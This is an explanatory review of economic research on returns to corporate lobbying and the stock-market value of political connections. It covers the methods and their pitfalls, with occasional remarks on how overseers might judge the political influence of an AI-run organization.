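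The coal coalition's figures show how this works. It spent an average of $291,588 on each policy it lobbied on, and the average policy was worth $802 million to it. Its return was 145.8 percent after costs, so each dollar brought in about $2.46 before costs:

$291,588 × 2.458 = about $717,000

$717,000 / $802 million = about 0.09 percent

Improving its odds by 0.09 percentage points, or about 1 chance in 1,100, was therefore enough to produce that return. The calculation is approximate because Kang averaged the returns on individual policies and subtracted a fixed cost for taking up each one. The return is also uncertain, with a confidence interval of 80 to 319 percent for coal.

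These returns depend heavily on the model. Lobbying reports show neither what a coalition spent on each policy nor what the policy was worth to it. Kang inferred both by assuming that each coalition keeps spending until its last dollar brings in exactly one dollar of expected benefit. When lobbying has such small effects, the expected gain G is roughly a constant times s^γ, and the assumption becomes

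γ × G / s = 1, so G / s = 1 / γ

With γ at 0.2885, the gain is about $3.47 per dollar spent, whatever the policy is worth. Subtracting the dollar spent leaves $2.47, and fixed costs account for most of the difference between that and the published returns of $1.37 to $1.52. The four coalitions differ greatly in size but have similar returns because, in this model, a more valuable policy attracts more spending without making each dollar much more profitable.

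Bombardini and Trebbi suspect that the model may be misspecified, meaning that its equations do not fit how lobbying works, because the estimated effect of spending is extremely weak and the estimated value of the average policy is very high. The same error could produce both results. If the estimated effect of lobbying is too low, the estimated value of policies has to be too high to account for why anyone pays for lobbying.

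Kang partly addresses this by comparing the model's estimates with spending amounts stated in bills. Those amounts averaged $736 million across 27 policies that involved direct government spending. The model's estimate for a policy that directly affected the renewable energy coalition was $770 million. Most of the 27 policies were grants and loans for renewable energy, so the check supports the model's values for that kind of subsidy but doesn't test its values for regulations.

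Kang found little sign that lobbying succeeds only after several years. Congress enacted only two of the 493 failed policies in the next four years, and both were measures to prevent oil spills that passed after the Deepwater Horizon disaster. A more serious limitation is that Kang's data cannot capture the returns to lobbying that shapes a proposal before anyone introduces it, or stops it from being introduced. Those returns could be higher than the ones Kang measured.

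### Lobbying and revenue

Huneeus and Kim estimated that 10 percent more lobbying raises a company's total revenue by 3 percent. Bigger companies lobby more anyway, so they looked for changes in lobbying that came from new congressional committee assignments rather than from company growth. When a member of Congress who represents the area around a company's headquarters joins a committee that handles the company's issues, lobbying becomes more valuable to that company. The method assumes that the company has no control over the assignment.

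The estimate implies a very high marginal return. The average company in Lincoln's data spent 22 cents on lobbying per $1,000 of sales, or about $1 for every $4,545. If revenue rises 0.3 percent for each 1 percent increase in lobbying, an additional dollar of lobbying would bring in about $1,360 of revenue (0.3 × 4,545). Even at a 5 percent profit margin, the company would earn about $68 before subtracting the dollar spent on lobbying.

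This estimate is hard to believe for large increases in lobbying. It implies that doubling a lobbying budget would raise revenue by 23 percent (2^0.3 = 1.23), and few investments open to a large company could match that. The estimate is also about ten times as large as the one from a simple comparison of lobbying and revenue. Huneeus and Kim conclude that simple comparisons are misleading. But a politician on a relevant committee might also help local employers without any lobbying, and their method would count that help as an effect of lobbying.

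In their 2018 draft, Huneeus and Kim also estimate that lobbying reduces productivity across the US economy by 22 percent, mainly because politically active companies grow at the expense of more efficient ones. The other 41 percent or so of the loss comes from companies that never start.

Other research reaches the opposite conclusion. *Lobbying, Trade, and Misallocation* (Choi 2021) shows that lobbying can raise productivity if the most productive companies face the heaviest taxes and restrictions, because they can lobby to reduce them. According to *Lobbying, Trade, and Endogenous Misallocation* (Malkov 2021), a commentary on Choi's work, Choi finds that US productivity would be 4 to 7 percent lower without lobbying. A company's high return from lobbying therefore does not show whether its lobbying harms everyone else.

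### Tullock's puzzle

If political spending pays so well, companies should spend much more on it, until the next dollar earns no more than it would elsewhere. The economist Gordon Tullock raised this problem about campaign contributions in 1972, and economists now call it Tullock's puzzle.

Bombardini and Trebbi compare American farm subsidies with campaign contributions from agricultural businesses. In 2000, the subsidies came to $22 billion, while the businesses' political action committees gave less than $3.7 million during that election cycle. That is about $6,000 of subsidy for each dollar given, or a return of roughly 600,000 percent. Donors rarely reach the legal limits on contributions, so those limits do not explain the small sums.

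Bombardini and Trebbi answer that farmers also have votes to offer. From the way donations varied across congressional districts, they estimated that it costs a politician $200 to $400 in campaign spending to win one vote. About 4 million voters had ties to farming. At $400 each, their votes were worth $1.6 billion, which reduces the return to a more plausible figure:

$22 billion / ($3.7 million + $1.6 billion) = $13.70 per dollar

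At $200 a vote, it would be about $27. Neither figure subtracts the cost.

Their data on donations fit this explanation. An industry's contributions in a district rise with the number of people it employs there, up to about 18,000, and then fall. An industry with more workers than that can apparently rely on their votes. An AI-run organization with few employees would lack such votes, so it might need to spend more than an ordinary company of the same size to have the same influence.

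The $6,000 figure also credits the donors with the entire subsidy. Congress had been subsidizing farmers for decades and would probably have continued without the $3.7 million. The donations would have paid for themselves if they had raised the chance of getting the subsidies by 0.017 percentage points. The lobbying for the 2004 tax holiday would have paid for itself by raising that law's chances by 0.45 points. Dividing the full value of an average policy by the coal coalition's spending would give an apparent return of $2,750 per dollar, compared with $2.46 in Kang's calculation. This method can therefore produce huge ratios even when money has very little influence.

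Diminishing returns may also help explain the small budgets. A company can earn a lot on its first $100,000 of lobbying and almost nothing on its next $1 million. In Kang's model the last dollar earns no profit, so the coalitions have no reason to spend more. But this is an assumption of the model, and it conflicts with the estimates by Richter and colleagues and by Huneeus and Kim, which imply high returns on additional spending. If those estimates are right, diminishing returns do not explain why budgets are so small.

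Kang considers average returns of over 130 percent puzzling too, since lobbyists could apparently charge much more and don't. Kang's explanation is friction in the market for influence, such as limited access to politicians and the difficulty of organizing companies with a shared interest. The cost of starting to lobby, which Kerr and colleagues studied, would have a similar effect. Lobbying may also be less profitable than most of these studies suggest. Lee and Lincoln (2020), in *Is Lobbying Valuable?*, find that companies that lobby tend to have lower market values.

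Small lobbying budgets are normal even when billions of dollars are at stake. An AI-run organization that spent $300,000 on a rule worth $800 million to it would be spending about as much as the coal coalition did, so the low figure alone would not suggest hidden lobbying. Its apparent return would have to be compared with one calculated in the same way, because the measures differ, as the table shows.

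| Study | Outcome | Measured return | Average or marginal | Cost subtracted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alexander and colleagues | Tax saved on foreign profits | About $220 per $1 of lobbying | Average | Yes |
| Richter and colleagues | Effective tax rate in the next year | 0.5 to 1.6 points lower for 1% more lobbying | Marginal | No |
| Kang | Expected benefit from changing an energy policy's chances | $1.37 to $1.52 per $1 of lobbying | Average | Yes |
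| Huneeus and Kim | Company revenue | 3% higher for 10% more lobbying | Marginal | No |
| Bombardini and Trebbi, donations only | Farm subsidies | About $6,000 per $1 of campaign contributions | Average | No |
| Bombardini and Trebbi, donations and votes | Farm subsidies | $13.70 per $1 of contributions and estimated vote value | Average | No |

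## How much of the measured return does lobbying cause?

Dividing a company's tax saving by its lobbying bill credits lobbying with the whole saving. Lobbying caused only the part that exceeds what the company would have saved anyway, and nobody can observe what it would have saved anyway. Bombardini and Trebbi say the crux of empirical work on lobbying is the policy that officials would have adopted without the company's influence.

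The measured return on lobbying can be much larger than the return that lobbying causes. Suppose 100 companies each spend $1 million on a lobbying campaign. Ten campaigns succeed, and each success is worth $50 million. Eight of those ten companies would have got the same result without lobbying.

| What the observer counts | Benefit | Cost | Benefit per dollar, before subtracting the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
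| Winning campaigns only | $500 million | $10 million | $50 |
| All campaigns | $500 million | $100 million | $5 |
| All campaigns, but only the two successes that lobbying caused | $100 million | $100 million | $1 |

As a group the companies only broke even, yet an observer who looked at the winners would report $50 per dollar.

All three figures are average returns, and the marginal return can be quite different. If the two extra successes depended only on the first $500,000 of each campaign, that half of the money returned $2 per dollar and the rest returned nothing.

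### Where the estimates go wrong

Companies lobby more when they expect to win. The 2004 tax holiday became realistic only after the European Union put tariffs on some American exports in response to an illegal US export subsidy. Repealing the subsidy would bring the Treasury about $50 billion, and companies began proposing ways to use the money. According to Chen and colleagues, companies with profits abroad lobbied for the holiday in mid-2004, as some form of corporate tax relief became more likely.

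By contrast, a later campaign ended early. Apple, Cisco, Google, Microsoft and others formed a coalition in 2011 to win a second tax holiday, but stopped in March 2012, after spending $760,000, when they realized that Congress had little interest. If companies expand promising campaigns and abandon hopeless ones, spending will rise with success even where it has no effect, a problem called endogeneity.

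Researchers also tend to study provisions that passed, such as the 2004 holiday, rather than failures such as the 2011 campaign, which is a form of selection bias. *Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, 2008) argues that political scientists have struggled to generalize about lobbying because they often choose issues that are well publicized or close to a final decision.

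Some of the return that a study attributes to lobbying may come from other channels of influence. Among the companies Chen and colleagues studied, those that spent more on lobbying also tended to give more through their PACs (correlation 0.61). They estimate that an extra $100,000 in PAC contributions was associated with $15.6 million in tax savings, or $156 per dollar. Adding these savings to the ones they link to lobbying would count some of the same money twice. Neither estimate includes gifts to groups that keep their donors secret.

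Finally, a general law also benefits companies that did not lobby for it. More than 50 multinationals formed one coalition for the 2004 tax holiday, and a second coalition represented over 30 more. But 843 companies used the holiday, so most of them belonged to neither. A coalition member that had not lobbied would have received the same low rate if the others had still won. Its own lobbying therefore helped it only by making the law more likely to pass.

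### Separating the effect of lobbying from the kind of company that lobbies

In Lee and Lincoln's data, companies earned an average of $788 million in years when they lobbied, compared with $38 million for companies that did not. Lobbying did not produce the whole $750 million difference, because companies that lobby are already larger than others in the year they start lobbying.

Researchers use a selection model to try to remove this advantage. The model estimates together which companies choose to lobby and what happens to them afterwards. If companies with good prospects are more likely to lobby, the model subtracts the effect of those prospects from the apparent benefit. The method works only if the model correctly describes the choice to lobby, including the influence of things researchers can't see, such as a manager's private knowledge of a coming opportunity.

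Many selection models assume a specific formula for that hidden influence. Lee and Lincoln instead calculate upper and lower limits for the effect of lobbying, which requires weaker assumptions. They still find that lobbying lowers a company's market value relative to the cost of replacing its assets. The high earnings of companies that lobby are therefore poor evidence that lobbying is profitable.

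### A second estimate for the 2004 tax holiday

Chen and colleagues approached the same problem with an instrumental variable, which is something that changes how much a company lobbies but has no other connection to the outcome. If lobbying costs one company more than another for a reason unrelated to their taxes, any resulting difference in their tax savings must come from lobbying.

For each of 511 companies, they found the member of Congress who received the most money from the company's PAC in 2001–2002. Their instrument was that politician's ideology, on a scale from −1 (liberal) to +1 (conservative). They reasoned that a conservative ally would favor low taxes anyway, so the company would have less need to lobby. They used ideology and the company's finances to predict the change in its lobbying, then compared the predicted change with the money the company brought home.

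They estimate that an extra $1 million of lobbying was associated with $32.35 million in tax savings for a company with the sample's median assets, $5.09 billion. Before subtracting the cost, that is $32 per dollar, far below the $220 in the earlier study. Their formula uses the cube root of the lobbying increase:

cube root of $1,000,000 = 100

100 × 0.000794 = 7.94 percent of assets brought home, or about $404 million

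$404 million × 85 percent × (35 percent − 25.59 percent) = about $32 million saved

The last line applies the holiday's 85 percent exemption and subtracts foreign taxes, at a median rate of 25.59 percent, because US law already gave companies credit for them. Each dollar brought home therefore saved about 8 cents. The $220 estimate seems to be based on a saving of nearly 30 cents per dollar, which would have come to about $120 million on the same $404 million. Chen and colleagues attribute their lower return to their statistical method, but the treatment of foreign taxes accounts for a factor of about 3.7 and everything else for a factor of only about 1.8.

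The cube root also means that the return per dollar falls as lobbying spending rises, so the $32 figure does not apply to every amount. By the same formula, an extra $100,000 of lobbying returns about $150 per dollar, and an extra $8 million returns about $8 per dollar. The last dollar of the first million returns about $11. The "median firm" is a hypothetical company of median size. At least half of the companies in the sample reported no lobbying spending in 2003–2004, and at least half brought no money home.

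One objection to the instrument is that ideology barely predicts the change in lobbying. Chen and colleagues cite an F-statistic of 8.94 as the minimum for a reliable instrument, but the F-statistic for the $32 estimate is 2.79. Ideology predicts total lobbying spending much better, with an F-statistic of 39.59, and the estimate based on that total is only $7.21 in savings per $1 of lobbying.

With a single instrument, each estimate is essentially a ratio:

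effect of lobbying = (difference in money brought home per point of ideology) / (difference in lobbying per point of ideology)

Each estimate divides the instrument's link to money brought home by its link to lobbying. If the instrument is weak, its link to lobbying is small and uncertain, so the result can swing widely. Both estimates use the same link to money brought home. A company whose ally was one point more conservative brought home less money, by about 1 percent of its assets. Dividing this by the weak link to changes in lobbying leads to $32, and dividing it by the stronger link to total lobbying leads to $7. The two estimates do not confirm each other, because both depend on the same pattern in money brought home. The evidence for that pattern is only moderate (p = 0.08, above the usual cutoff of 0.05).

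The other objection is that an ally's ideology may be related to a company's foreign profits for reasons other than lobbying. Technology companies and drugmakers, for example, may have more liberal allies because of where they are based, and may also hold more profit in low-tax countries. If so, they would bring home more money whether or not they lobbied. Chen and colleagues control for several financial differences but not for industry. Alexander and colleagues found that industry and size were the best predictors of how much a company brought home.

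Chen and colleagues treat their figures as upper limits because the figures exclude any lobbying before 2003 for the holiday. It is plausible that their instrument should lower the estimate. When they repeated the calculation for total spending without it, the savings were about three times as large, at $21.6 million.

### When universities lobby for their own grants

*Academic Earmarks and the Returns to Lobbying* (de Figueiredo and Silverman, 2002) studies university lobbying for earmarks, a case that avoids several of these problems. An earmark is money that Congress sets aside in a spending bill for a named recipient. Universities can't fund PACs, and nearly all their lobbying is for earmarks, so other political spending is less likely to distort the result. An earmark also has a stated dollar value and goes to one university, or sometimes a few, so the benefits don't spread to everyone.

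The data cover 2,382 universities and colleges from 1997 to 1999. Those that lobbied spent an average of $125,726 a year and received $1.92 million in earmarks, an apparent return of about $15 per dollar. But universities with a senator on the Appropriations Committee, which writes spending bills, received just over twice as much as others while lobbying about 40 percent less. A comparison that ignored committee membership could therefore make lobbying look less useful than it is.

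Changes in committee membership help separate the effect of a seat from lasting differences between states. After North Carolina lost its seat in the 1998 election, its universities lobbied much more, but their earmarks fell by half. Arizona gained a seat in 1999, and its universities' average earmarks rose by 41 percent while their lobbying stayed level.

A difference-in-differences study would compare such changes with those in states that neither gained nor lost a committee seat. If earmarks in those states had risen by 25 percent, the estimated effect of Arizona's new seat would be 16 percentage points. This assumes that Arizona's earmarks would otherwise have grown as fast as those in the other states. The assumption can fail when something else affects a state's earmarks. Arkansas lost its seat after 1998, but its earmarks rose, perhaps partly because President Clinton, a former governor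 of the state, was nearing the end of his second term.

De Figueiredo and Silverman estimated the effect of lobbying itself by relating earmarks to lobbying, committee seats, university quality and local conditions. For universities represented on neither chamber's committee, lobbying had no effect distinguishable from zero. The average lobbying university represented on the House committee received $15.64 per dollar spent on lobbying, but only $1.29 for one more dollar. With representation on the Senate committee, it received $11.79 per dollar spent and $1.00 for one more dollar. These returns are before subtracting the cost of lobbying, so universities represented on a committee could have earned a lot from lobbying as a whole and still have had no reason to spend more.

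The gap between average and marginal returns comes partly from the chosen formula, in which earmarks rise with the logarithm of lobbying. If L is lobbying spending and b measures its effect, then

average return = b × ln(L) / L

marginal return = b / L

The average return is always ln(L) times the marginal return, where L is lobbying spending. For spending of $125,726, ln(L) is 11.7, close to the ratio in both groups. De Figueiredo and Silverman tried a range of other formulas and still could not rule out a marginal return of $1.

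They also used two instruments. One was the university's overhead rate, the percentage added to federal research grants for running costs. A higher rate makes an earmark more valuable, and they thought politicians were unlikely to know each university's rate. The other was the previous year's lobbying, which is harder to defend. Congressional staff told them that requests do not carry over from one year to the next, but a leading earmark lobbyist's marketing material described a cycle of one to two years. With the instruments, the estimated extra benefit of lobbying for universities with a seat rose by about half, so correcting for endogeneity does not always lower the estimated return.

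Later figures for the marginal return are higher. Marginal Revolution's *Academic rent-seeking and direct appropriations* (2005) puts the gain from an extra dollar of lobbying at $1.56 without a committee member and more than $4.50 with one. The journal version of *Academic Earmarks and the Returns to Lobbying* (de Figueiredo and Silverman, 2006) estimates that 10 percent more lobbying brought 2.8 percent more earmarks with a House seat and 3.5 percent more with a Senate seat. At the average lobbying and earmark amounts in the 2002 draft, an extra dollar would bring about $4.30 with a House seat and $5.30 with a Senate seat. The size of the marginal return is uncertain, but in every version lobbying paid much better with a committee member.

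An AI-run organization's return could likewise depend on who represents its district, so two organizations with the same budget and conduct could get very different returns.

### Ninety-eight issues, whether or not anything happened

Baumgartner and colleagues avoided selecting for lobbying success by sampling the issues lobbyists were working on. They picked organizations from lobbying reports, giving the most active a higher chance of selection, and asked an in-house lobbyist at each for the latest federal issue they had worked on. The issues ranged from trade with China to the fees that clinical social workers receive for treating patients in nursing facilities. The researchers then followed 98 issues for about four years.

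In *Lobbying and Policy Change in Washington*, a set of lecture slides on the project, Baumgartner (2008) reports that existing policy survived on most of the issues, 68 after two years and 58 after four. The researchers identified 214 "sides", each made up of everyone who wanted the same outcome. When one side of an issue had large resources, the other side tended to have them too (correlation 0.44). The table shows how often the side with more of each resource won.

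| Resource | Issues won by the side with more of it | Number of issues compared |
|---|---|---|
| High-level government allies | 78% | 23 |
| Former officials working as lobbyists | 63% | 35 |
| Lobbying spending | 52% | 58 |
| Campaign contributions | 50% | 58 |

The side that spent more on lobbying won only about half the time. But with only 58 issues, the result is consistent with a true success rate of about 39 to 65 percent. The spending figures are also each organization's total lobbying budget, so a rich association with little interest in an issue still added its whole budget to its side. This could hide the effect of money spent on the issue itself.

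When Baumgartner took other influences into account, resources did help. The estimated chance of defending existing policy for two years rose from 76 percent for a side with relatively few resources to 94 percent for a side with many. For sides seeking change, the chance of success rose from 17 to 32 percent. The president's administration mattered more. Defenders of existing policy had an 88 percent chance of success if the administration was not pushing for change and 29 percent if it was. According to a description of the published *Lobbying and Policy Change*, resources explain less than 5 percent of the difference between successful and unsuccessful efforts.

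Money could influence policy even if the correlation were zero. Baumgartner argues that existing policy reflects earlier contests, which wealthy groups often won. If policy depends on power plus chance, a change in policy depends on a *change* in power plus chance, and power rarely shifts much in two years. New spending can therefore be unrelated to new laws even if existing laws favor the rich. The Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014) adds that a small group of leading organizations may regularly get the policies it wants even when the two sides have similar total resources.

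When companies lobby against each other, the return on one company's spending also depends on whether its opponent would have kept spending. Suppose two companies each spend $1 million fighting over a rule worth $50 million, and the rule stays as it is. If either company had stopped alone, it might have lost the $50 million. If both had stopped, the rule might have stayed the same and each would have saved $1 million.

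### How suspicious is a high return?

In the invented example, 10 of 100 ordinary campaigns win and show a return of $50 per dollar spent. Suppose an organization using improper influence would win 30 times in 100. An observer who put the chance of impropriety at 1 in 100 should raise it only to about 3 in 100 after seeing one win. If the prize were ten times larger, the apparent return would rise to $500 per dollar, but the evidence of impropriety would be no stronger.

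The ratio also rises with an organization's size. Chen and colleagues estimate that an extra $1 million of lobbying is associated with $11.5 million in savings for a company with $1.8 billion in assets and $108 million for one with $17 billion. The estimates differ because the formula ties the benefit to assets. A large AI-run organization could therefore show a very high return because it had more to gain.

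An overseer who investigates an AI-run organization because it has just won something valuable makes the same mistake as a researcher who studies only laws that passed. The estimated return should also include the organization's failed campaigns. A long run of wins would be more informative than one very high return, but it could still have an innocent explanation. An organization that forecast Congress unusually well could win often by dropping weak campaigns early, as the technology companies did in 2012.

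A better test is to compare the AI-run organization with similar companies that did not lobby. If they gained as much from the same law in proportion to their size, the organization's high return shows little about its influence. If only the organization benefited, its lobbying deserves a closer look, although ordinary companies also seek narrow favors, as Bose did with the import duty on its headphones.

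## How much are political connections worth to shareholders?

Researchers can also use share prices to estimate what political influence is worth, without tracing lobbying money to a particular law. If shares of firms close to a politician fall when that politician suddenly loses power, the drop reflects what investors thought the tie was worth. Estimates range from zero, for firms with ties to US Vice President Dick Cheney, to nearly a quarter of a firm's value, for the firms closest to President Suharto of Indonesia.

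A political connection is a personal or financial tie between a firm and an official, such as a board seat, a past job or a donation. Most share-price studies measure the value of connections, but a few apply the same method to lobbying.

### How an event study works

An event study measures how a share price reacts to news, compared with what the market's movement predicts. The researcher takes daily prices from before the news, often about a year of them, and fits a straight line:

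share's return = α + β × market's return + error

Here β measures how strongly the share moves with the market, and α is its average daily return when the market is flat. The researcher uses this line to predict the share's return on the days of the news, then subtracts the prediction from what happened:

abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market's return)

Suppose a firm's α is 0.02 percent and its β is 1.2. On the day a political ally resigns, the market rises 0.5 percent and the firm's shares fall 2 percent. The predicted return is 0.62 percent, so the abnormal return is −2.62 percent. The next day the market falls 1 percent and the shares fall 1.5 percent. The predicted return is −1.18 percent, so the abnormal return is −0.32 percent. The cumulative abnormal return over the two days is −2.94 percent, a loss of about $294 million for a firm worth $10 billion.

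A single company's share price can easily move that much for unrelated reasons, so researchers compare many firms with stronger and weaker ties. They also need an unexpected event, because investors will already have traded on one they expected.

### Rumors about Suharto's health

*Estimating the Value of Political Connections* (Fisman, 2001) studies Indonesia because Suharto had held most of the political power there for decades. A Jakarta consulting firm had rated the country's 25 largest business groups from 1 to 5 by how much their profits depended on political connections. Companies owned by Suharto's children scored 5. Fisman tracked the share prices of the groups' 79 listed firms during six episodes between 1995 and 1997 when rumors about Suharto's health reached the stock exchange.

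Firms with higher ratings lost more in all six episodes. In July 1996, each additional rating point was associated with a further loss of 0.95 percentage points, so the most dependent firms fell about 3.8 percentage points more than the least dependent. In the mildest episode, that gap was about 1 percentage point.

These losses understate the full value of the connections, because Suharto stayed in office. If a connection made up 20 percent of a firm's value and a rumor raised the chance of losing it by 10 percentage points, the shares should have fallen by only 2 percent. To estimate the full value, Fisman asked investment bankers in Jakarta how far the market would drop if Suharto died suddenly. The most common answer was 20 percent. In his data, each 1 percent drop in the market, after allowing for movements elsewhere in Asia, added 0.28 points to the loss per rating point:

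0.19 + 0.28 × 20 = about 5.8 points per rating point

5.8 × 4 = about 23 points between the lowest and highest ratings

Fisman warns that this calculation goes far beyond his data. His formula implies that the market fell by less than 3 percent in the worst of the six episodes, so the imagined crash is about seven times larger than any of those falls. Statistical uncertainty in the 0.28 alone means the gap could be anywhere from about 6 to 40 points. The connections were clearly valuable, but the figure of 23 is a rough estimate.

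Fisman tested whether dependent firms simply react more to any bad news. He found no link between ratings and returns in the week after Indonesia floated its currency in August 1997 or in the days after large falls in the US market.

The stock market's reaction to Suharto's actual fall in May 1998 can't be used to measure what connections to him were worth. Investors had expected his fall for months, his successor was an old ally, and riots and a currency collapse were moving share prices at the same time.

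### The senator who changed parties

In May 2001, Senator Jim Jeffords unexpectedly left the Republican Party, giving the Democrats control of an evenly divided US Senate. *The Jeffords Effect* (Jayachandran 2004) compared how the shares of 498 of the largest US firms performed over the week the news came out. It measured each firm's political alignment by its "soft money", the unlimited donations that firms could then make to national parties.

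Firms that gave to the Republicans donated $250,000 on average, and a donation of that size was associated with a loss of 0.8 percent of market value. The same amount given to the Democrats was associated with a gain of about 0.4 percent, though that estimate was too imprecise to rule out zero.

Firms lost about $2,300 of market value for each dollar they had given to the Republicans. This overstates the return on donations. Jayachandran reduces the figure to $46 per dollar by assuming that firms had donated at the same rate for ten years and that soft money was a tenth of their political spending. If firms donated to buy favors, and their party had a 50 percent chance of winning the Senate and then a 50 percent chance of delivering the favors, the expected gain was $11.50 per dollar. If they donated only to help their party win, the expected gain was less than half a cent per dollar, because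 one more dollar almost never decided an election.

She considers both results implausible and concludes that firms mostly gave to politicians who already agreed with them, and that favors explain a small part of the effect. This assumes that firms donate more whenever donations earn extremely high returns, but Tullock's puzzle is that they don't seem to.

Industry may explain much of the pattern too. When Jayachandran compared firms within the same industry, the link between donations and abnormal returns was weaker and no longer distinguishable from zero. An oil company, for example, could lose value because the new Senate was less friendly to oil, regardless of the company's donations.

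Donations explained about 2 percent of the variation in abnormal returns that week. The standard deviation of those returns was 4.8 percentage points, nearly six times the loss for an average Republican donor, so nobody could have detected the effect from a single firm's share price.

### Why Cheney's ties seemed worthless and Geithner's did not

A change in Senate control affects laws for whole industries, so it provides little evidence about personal favors. Fisman, Fisman and colleagues (2012), in *Estimating the Value of Connections to Vice-President Cheney*, tested those more directly using firms linked to Cheney through corporate boards. They studied the market's reaction to his heart attacks and to his surprise choice of himself as George W. Bush's running mate while leading the search for one. They also checked whether the firms' value moved with the odds of a Bush victory in 2000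 or of a war in Iraq.

"Estimating the Value of Connections to Vice-President Cheney" found a precise estimate of zero in every case, and credits American institutions with limiting what officials can do for their friends. But the paper identifies ties through corporate board links, which are an imperfect measure of friendship. If only one linked firm in five had a real relationship with Cheney, the average would show only a fifth of what that relationship was worth.

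By contrast, Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues found in *The Value of Connections in Turbulent Times* that shares in firms connected to Timothy Geithner rose when he became the nominee for Treasury secretary in November 2008. During that financial crisis, a Treasury secretary could expect unusual freedom to decide which firms to help and how. The two results are compatible if a connection's value depends on how much an official can decide alone.

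Other American evidence is also mixed. Brown and Huang, in *All the President's Friends*, used White House visitor records from 2009 to 2015 and found positive abnormal returns around executives' meetings with senior policymakers. Those firms later received more government contracts and more favorable regulatory news. But executives may get meetings when their firms are already doing well in Washington. *Campaign Finance Regulations* examined rulings that affected hundreds of millions of dollars in corporate donations and found no apparent effect on the share prices of the firms involved. Milyo (2012), in *Stock Market Reactions to Political Events*, accepts that party control strongly affects the value of some firms, but argues that people often read too much into such studies.

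### What happened to firms that lobby when a lobbyist pleaded guilty

On January 3, 2006, the Washington lobbyist Jack Abramoff pleaded guilty to bribing officials. Borisov, Goldman and Gupta (2014), in *The corporate value of (corrupt) lobbying*, reasoned that politicians would distance themselves from lobbyists after the plea, which should hurt the firms that relied most on lobbying. They studied 617 firms that had been in the S&P 500 at some point between 2000 and 2008, of which 421 had lobbied in the three years before the plea.

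An extra $100,000 of lobbying over those three years was associated with a loss of about $1.2 million in market value in the three days around the plea, or $12 per dollar of lobbying. An extra $6.8 million was associated with a loss of about $49 million, or $7 per dollar. The loss per dollar falls because the estimate uses the logarithm of lobbying spending.

Borisov and colleagues treat these losses as a lower limit on what lobbying was worth, since the scandal restricted lobbying without ending it. That holds only if investors were reacting to lost influence. Firms that had recently faced enforcement action by the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, lost about $3.1 million per extra $100,000 spent on lobbying, compared with $1 million for other firms. Borisov and colleagues take this difference as a sign that some of lobbying's value came from unethical dealings.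 But investors may instead have feared that prosecutors would look next at firms with bad records, in which case part of the loss would reflect legal risk.

All the firms received the news on the same day, so something else that day, such as bad news for drugmakers, could have moved the returns of many firms that lobby heavily together. Such correlation would make the average return a less precise estimate of the news's effect. Suppose 400 firms have abnormal returns with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. If the returns are independent, the standard error of their average is 0.1 points, and an average loss of 0.7 percent is convincing. If every pair of returns has a correlation of 0.1, the standard error rises to about 0.64 points, and the same loss could easily be due to chance.

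Borisov and colleagues adjusted for this correlation and compared the result with returns on ordinary days. The link remained, and they found no similar link on the same date in the two previous years or the following one. Firms that had employed Abramoff or his close associates lost more than others, which also suggests that the plea was the cause.

### The weaker case of the 2007 lobbying reform

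The Honest Leadership and Open Government Act, which President Bush signed on September 14, 2007, tightened disclosure rules and restricted gifts from lobbyists. *How Does Lobbying Regulations Affect the Stock Prices of Firms That Lobby* reports that 482 firms that lobbied had abnormal losses of about 0.7 percent over the three days around the signing and up to 1.4 percent over 21 days.

Those figures are averages across all the lobbying firms, whatever they spent. With controls for size, share price and trading conditions, lobbying firms did no worse than firms that had not lobbied. But spending an extra percentage point of assets on lobbying was still associated with a loss of about 1.9 percent over 11 days. The average lobbying firm spent 0.14 percent of its assets, so its predicted loss was only about 0.27 percent.

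The timing of the losses is also odd. The study found no significant reaction when a senator introduced the bill, or when the Senate and then the House first passed it. Most of the losses came in the days just before the signing, when investors had little left to learn about whether the bill would become law. Borisov and colleagues found no significant effect from the same Act.

*Lobbying Legislation and Cumulative Abnormal Returns* (Stewart, 2018), a graduate report on the Act, gives another reason for doubt. In its largest sample, heavier lobbying was associated with larger losses under one method of calculating abnormal returns and smaller losses under another. The Abramoff study is therefore much better evidence that investors value lobbying.

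### Leaks and sudden deaths

If insiders trade before the news becomes public, some of the price change happens before the measurement starts, and the study usually understates the connection's value. Shares in Bimantara Citra, a company tied to Suharto's family, fell 10 percent overnight after the July 1996 announcement that Suharto had gone to Germany for medical checks. According to TEPAV, a Turkish think tank, the shares had started falling a few days earlier. Starting the measurement sooner would capture such trades but also include more price changes caused by unrelated news. When Fisman started one or two days earlier, his results weakened slightly in most episodes.

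Mara Faccio's 2006 study of firms in 35 countries found that a firm's value rose when its directors or large shareholders entered politics, but not when politicians joined its board. Leaks complicate these results too, because investors may have known about many of the moves in advance. David Parsley, who worked with her on a later study, told the Nashville radio station WPLN that reviewers kept raising this problem, so the two looked at deaths that nobody could have predicted.

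*Sudden Deaths*, by Faccio and Parsley, counts a firm as connected to a politician if its headquarters are in the politician's home town. Such firms lost 1.7 percent of their value on average when the politician died suddenly. WPLN reports an average loss of 4 percent when the politician was American, which counts against the theory that American institutions make connections worthless. However, a legislator can bring public spending to a home town without doing any one company a personal favor.

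A scandal at the PMA Group, a Washington lobbying firm, shows that leaks are not inevitable. The FBI raided its offices in November 2008, but the national press did not report the raid until February 2009. Borisov and colleagues found that companies that lobbied heavily suffered significant losses when the news came out, but not at the time of the raid.

### Prices measure expectations

In *Corruption Lecture 4*, a set of slides on Fisman's study, Olken asks whether share prices reveal anything that asking people for their opinions would not. Investors have a reason to judge carefully because their money is at stake, but they can still be wrong about what an official will do. In the case of the sudden deaths, they seem to have been right to expect some real loss, because home-town firms later had slower sales growth and less access to credit.

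A falling price also doesn't show why investors expect a loss. They might expect the firm to lose a favor, face retaliation from politicians it opposed, or suffer from a policy change that affects its whole industry. Overseers would view these causes very differently.

### Why institutions change the size of the effect

A connection is worth roughly the value of what an official can give, multiplied by the chance that the official gives it and nobody reverses it. Courts, competitive bidding, a free press and rival politicians all lower that chance. Under Suharto, most of these checks were weak, and a firm's prospects could depend on his health. Faccio found that ties between firms and politicians were also more common in countries with more corruption and more barriers to foreign investment.

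The same reasoning applies within a country. An AI-run organization could get far more value from a tie to an official who alone decides whether to license it than from a tie to one of 100 senators. An overseer should therefore compare the organization with firms whose contacts have similar discretion, and expect such ties to become more valuable in an emergency.

### When an organization has no traded shares

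An observer could still study listed firms with ties to the same official. That would show how much investors think such a connection is worth, but not whether this organization benefits from its own.

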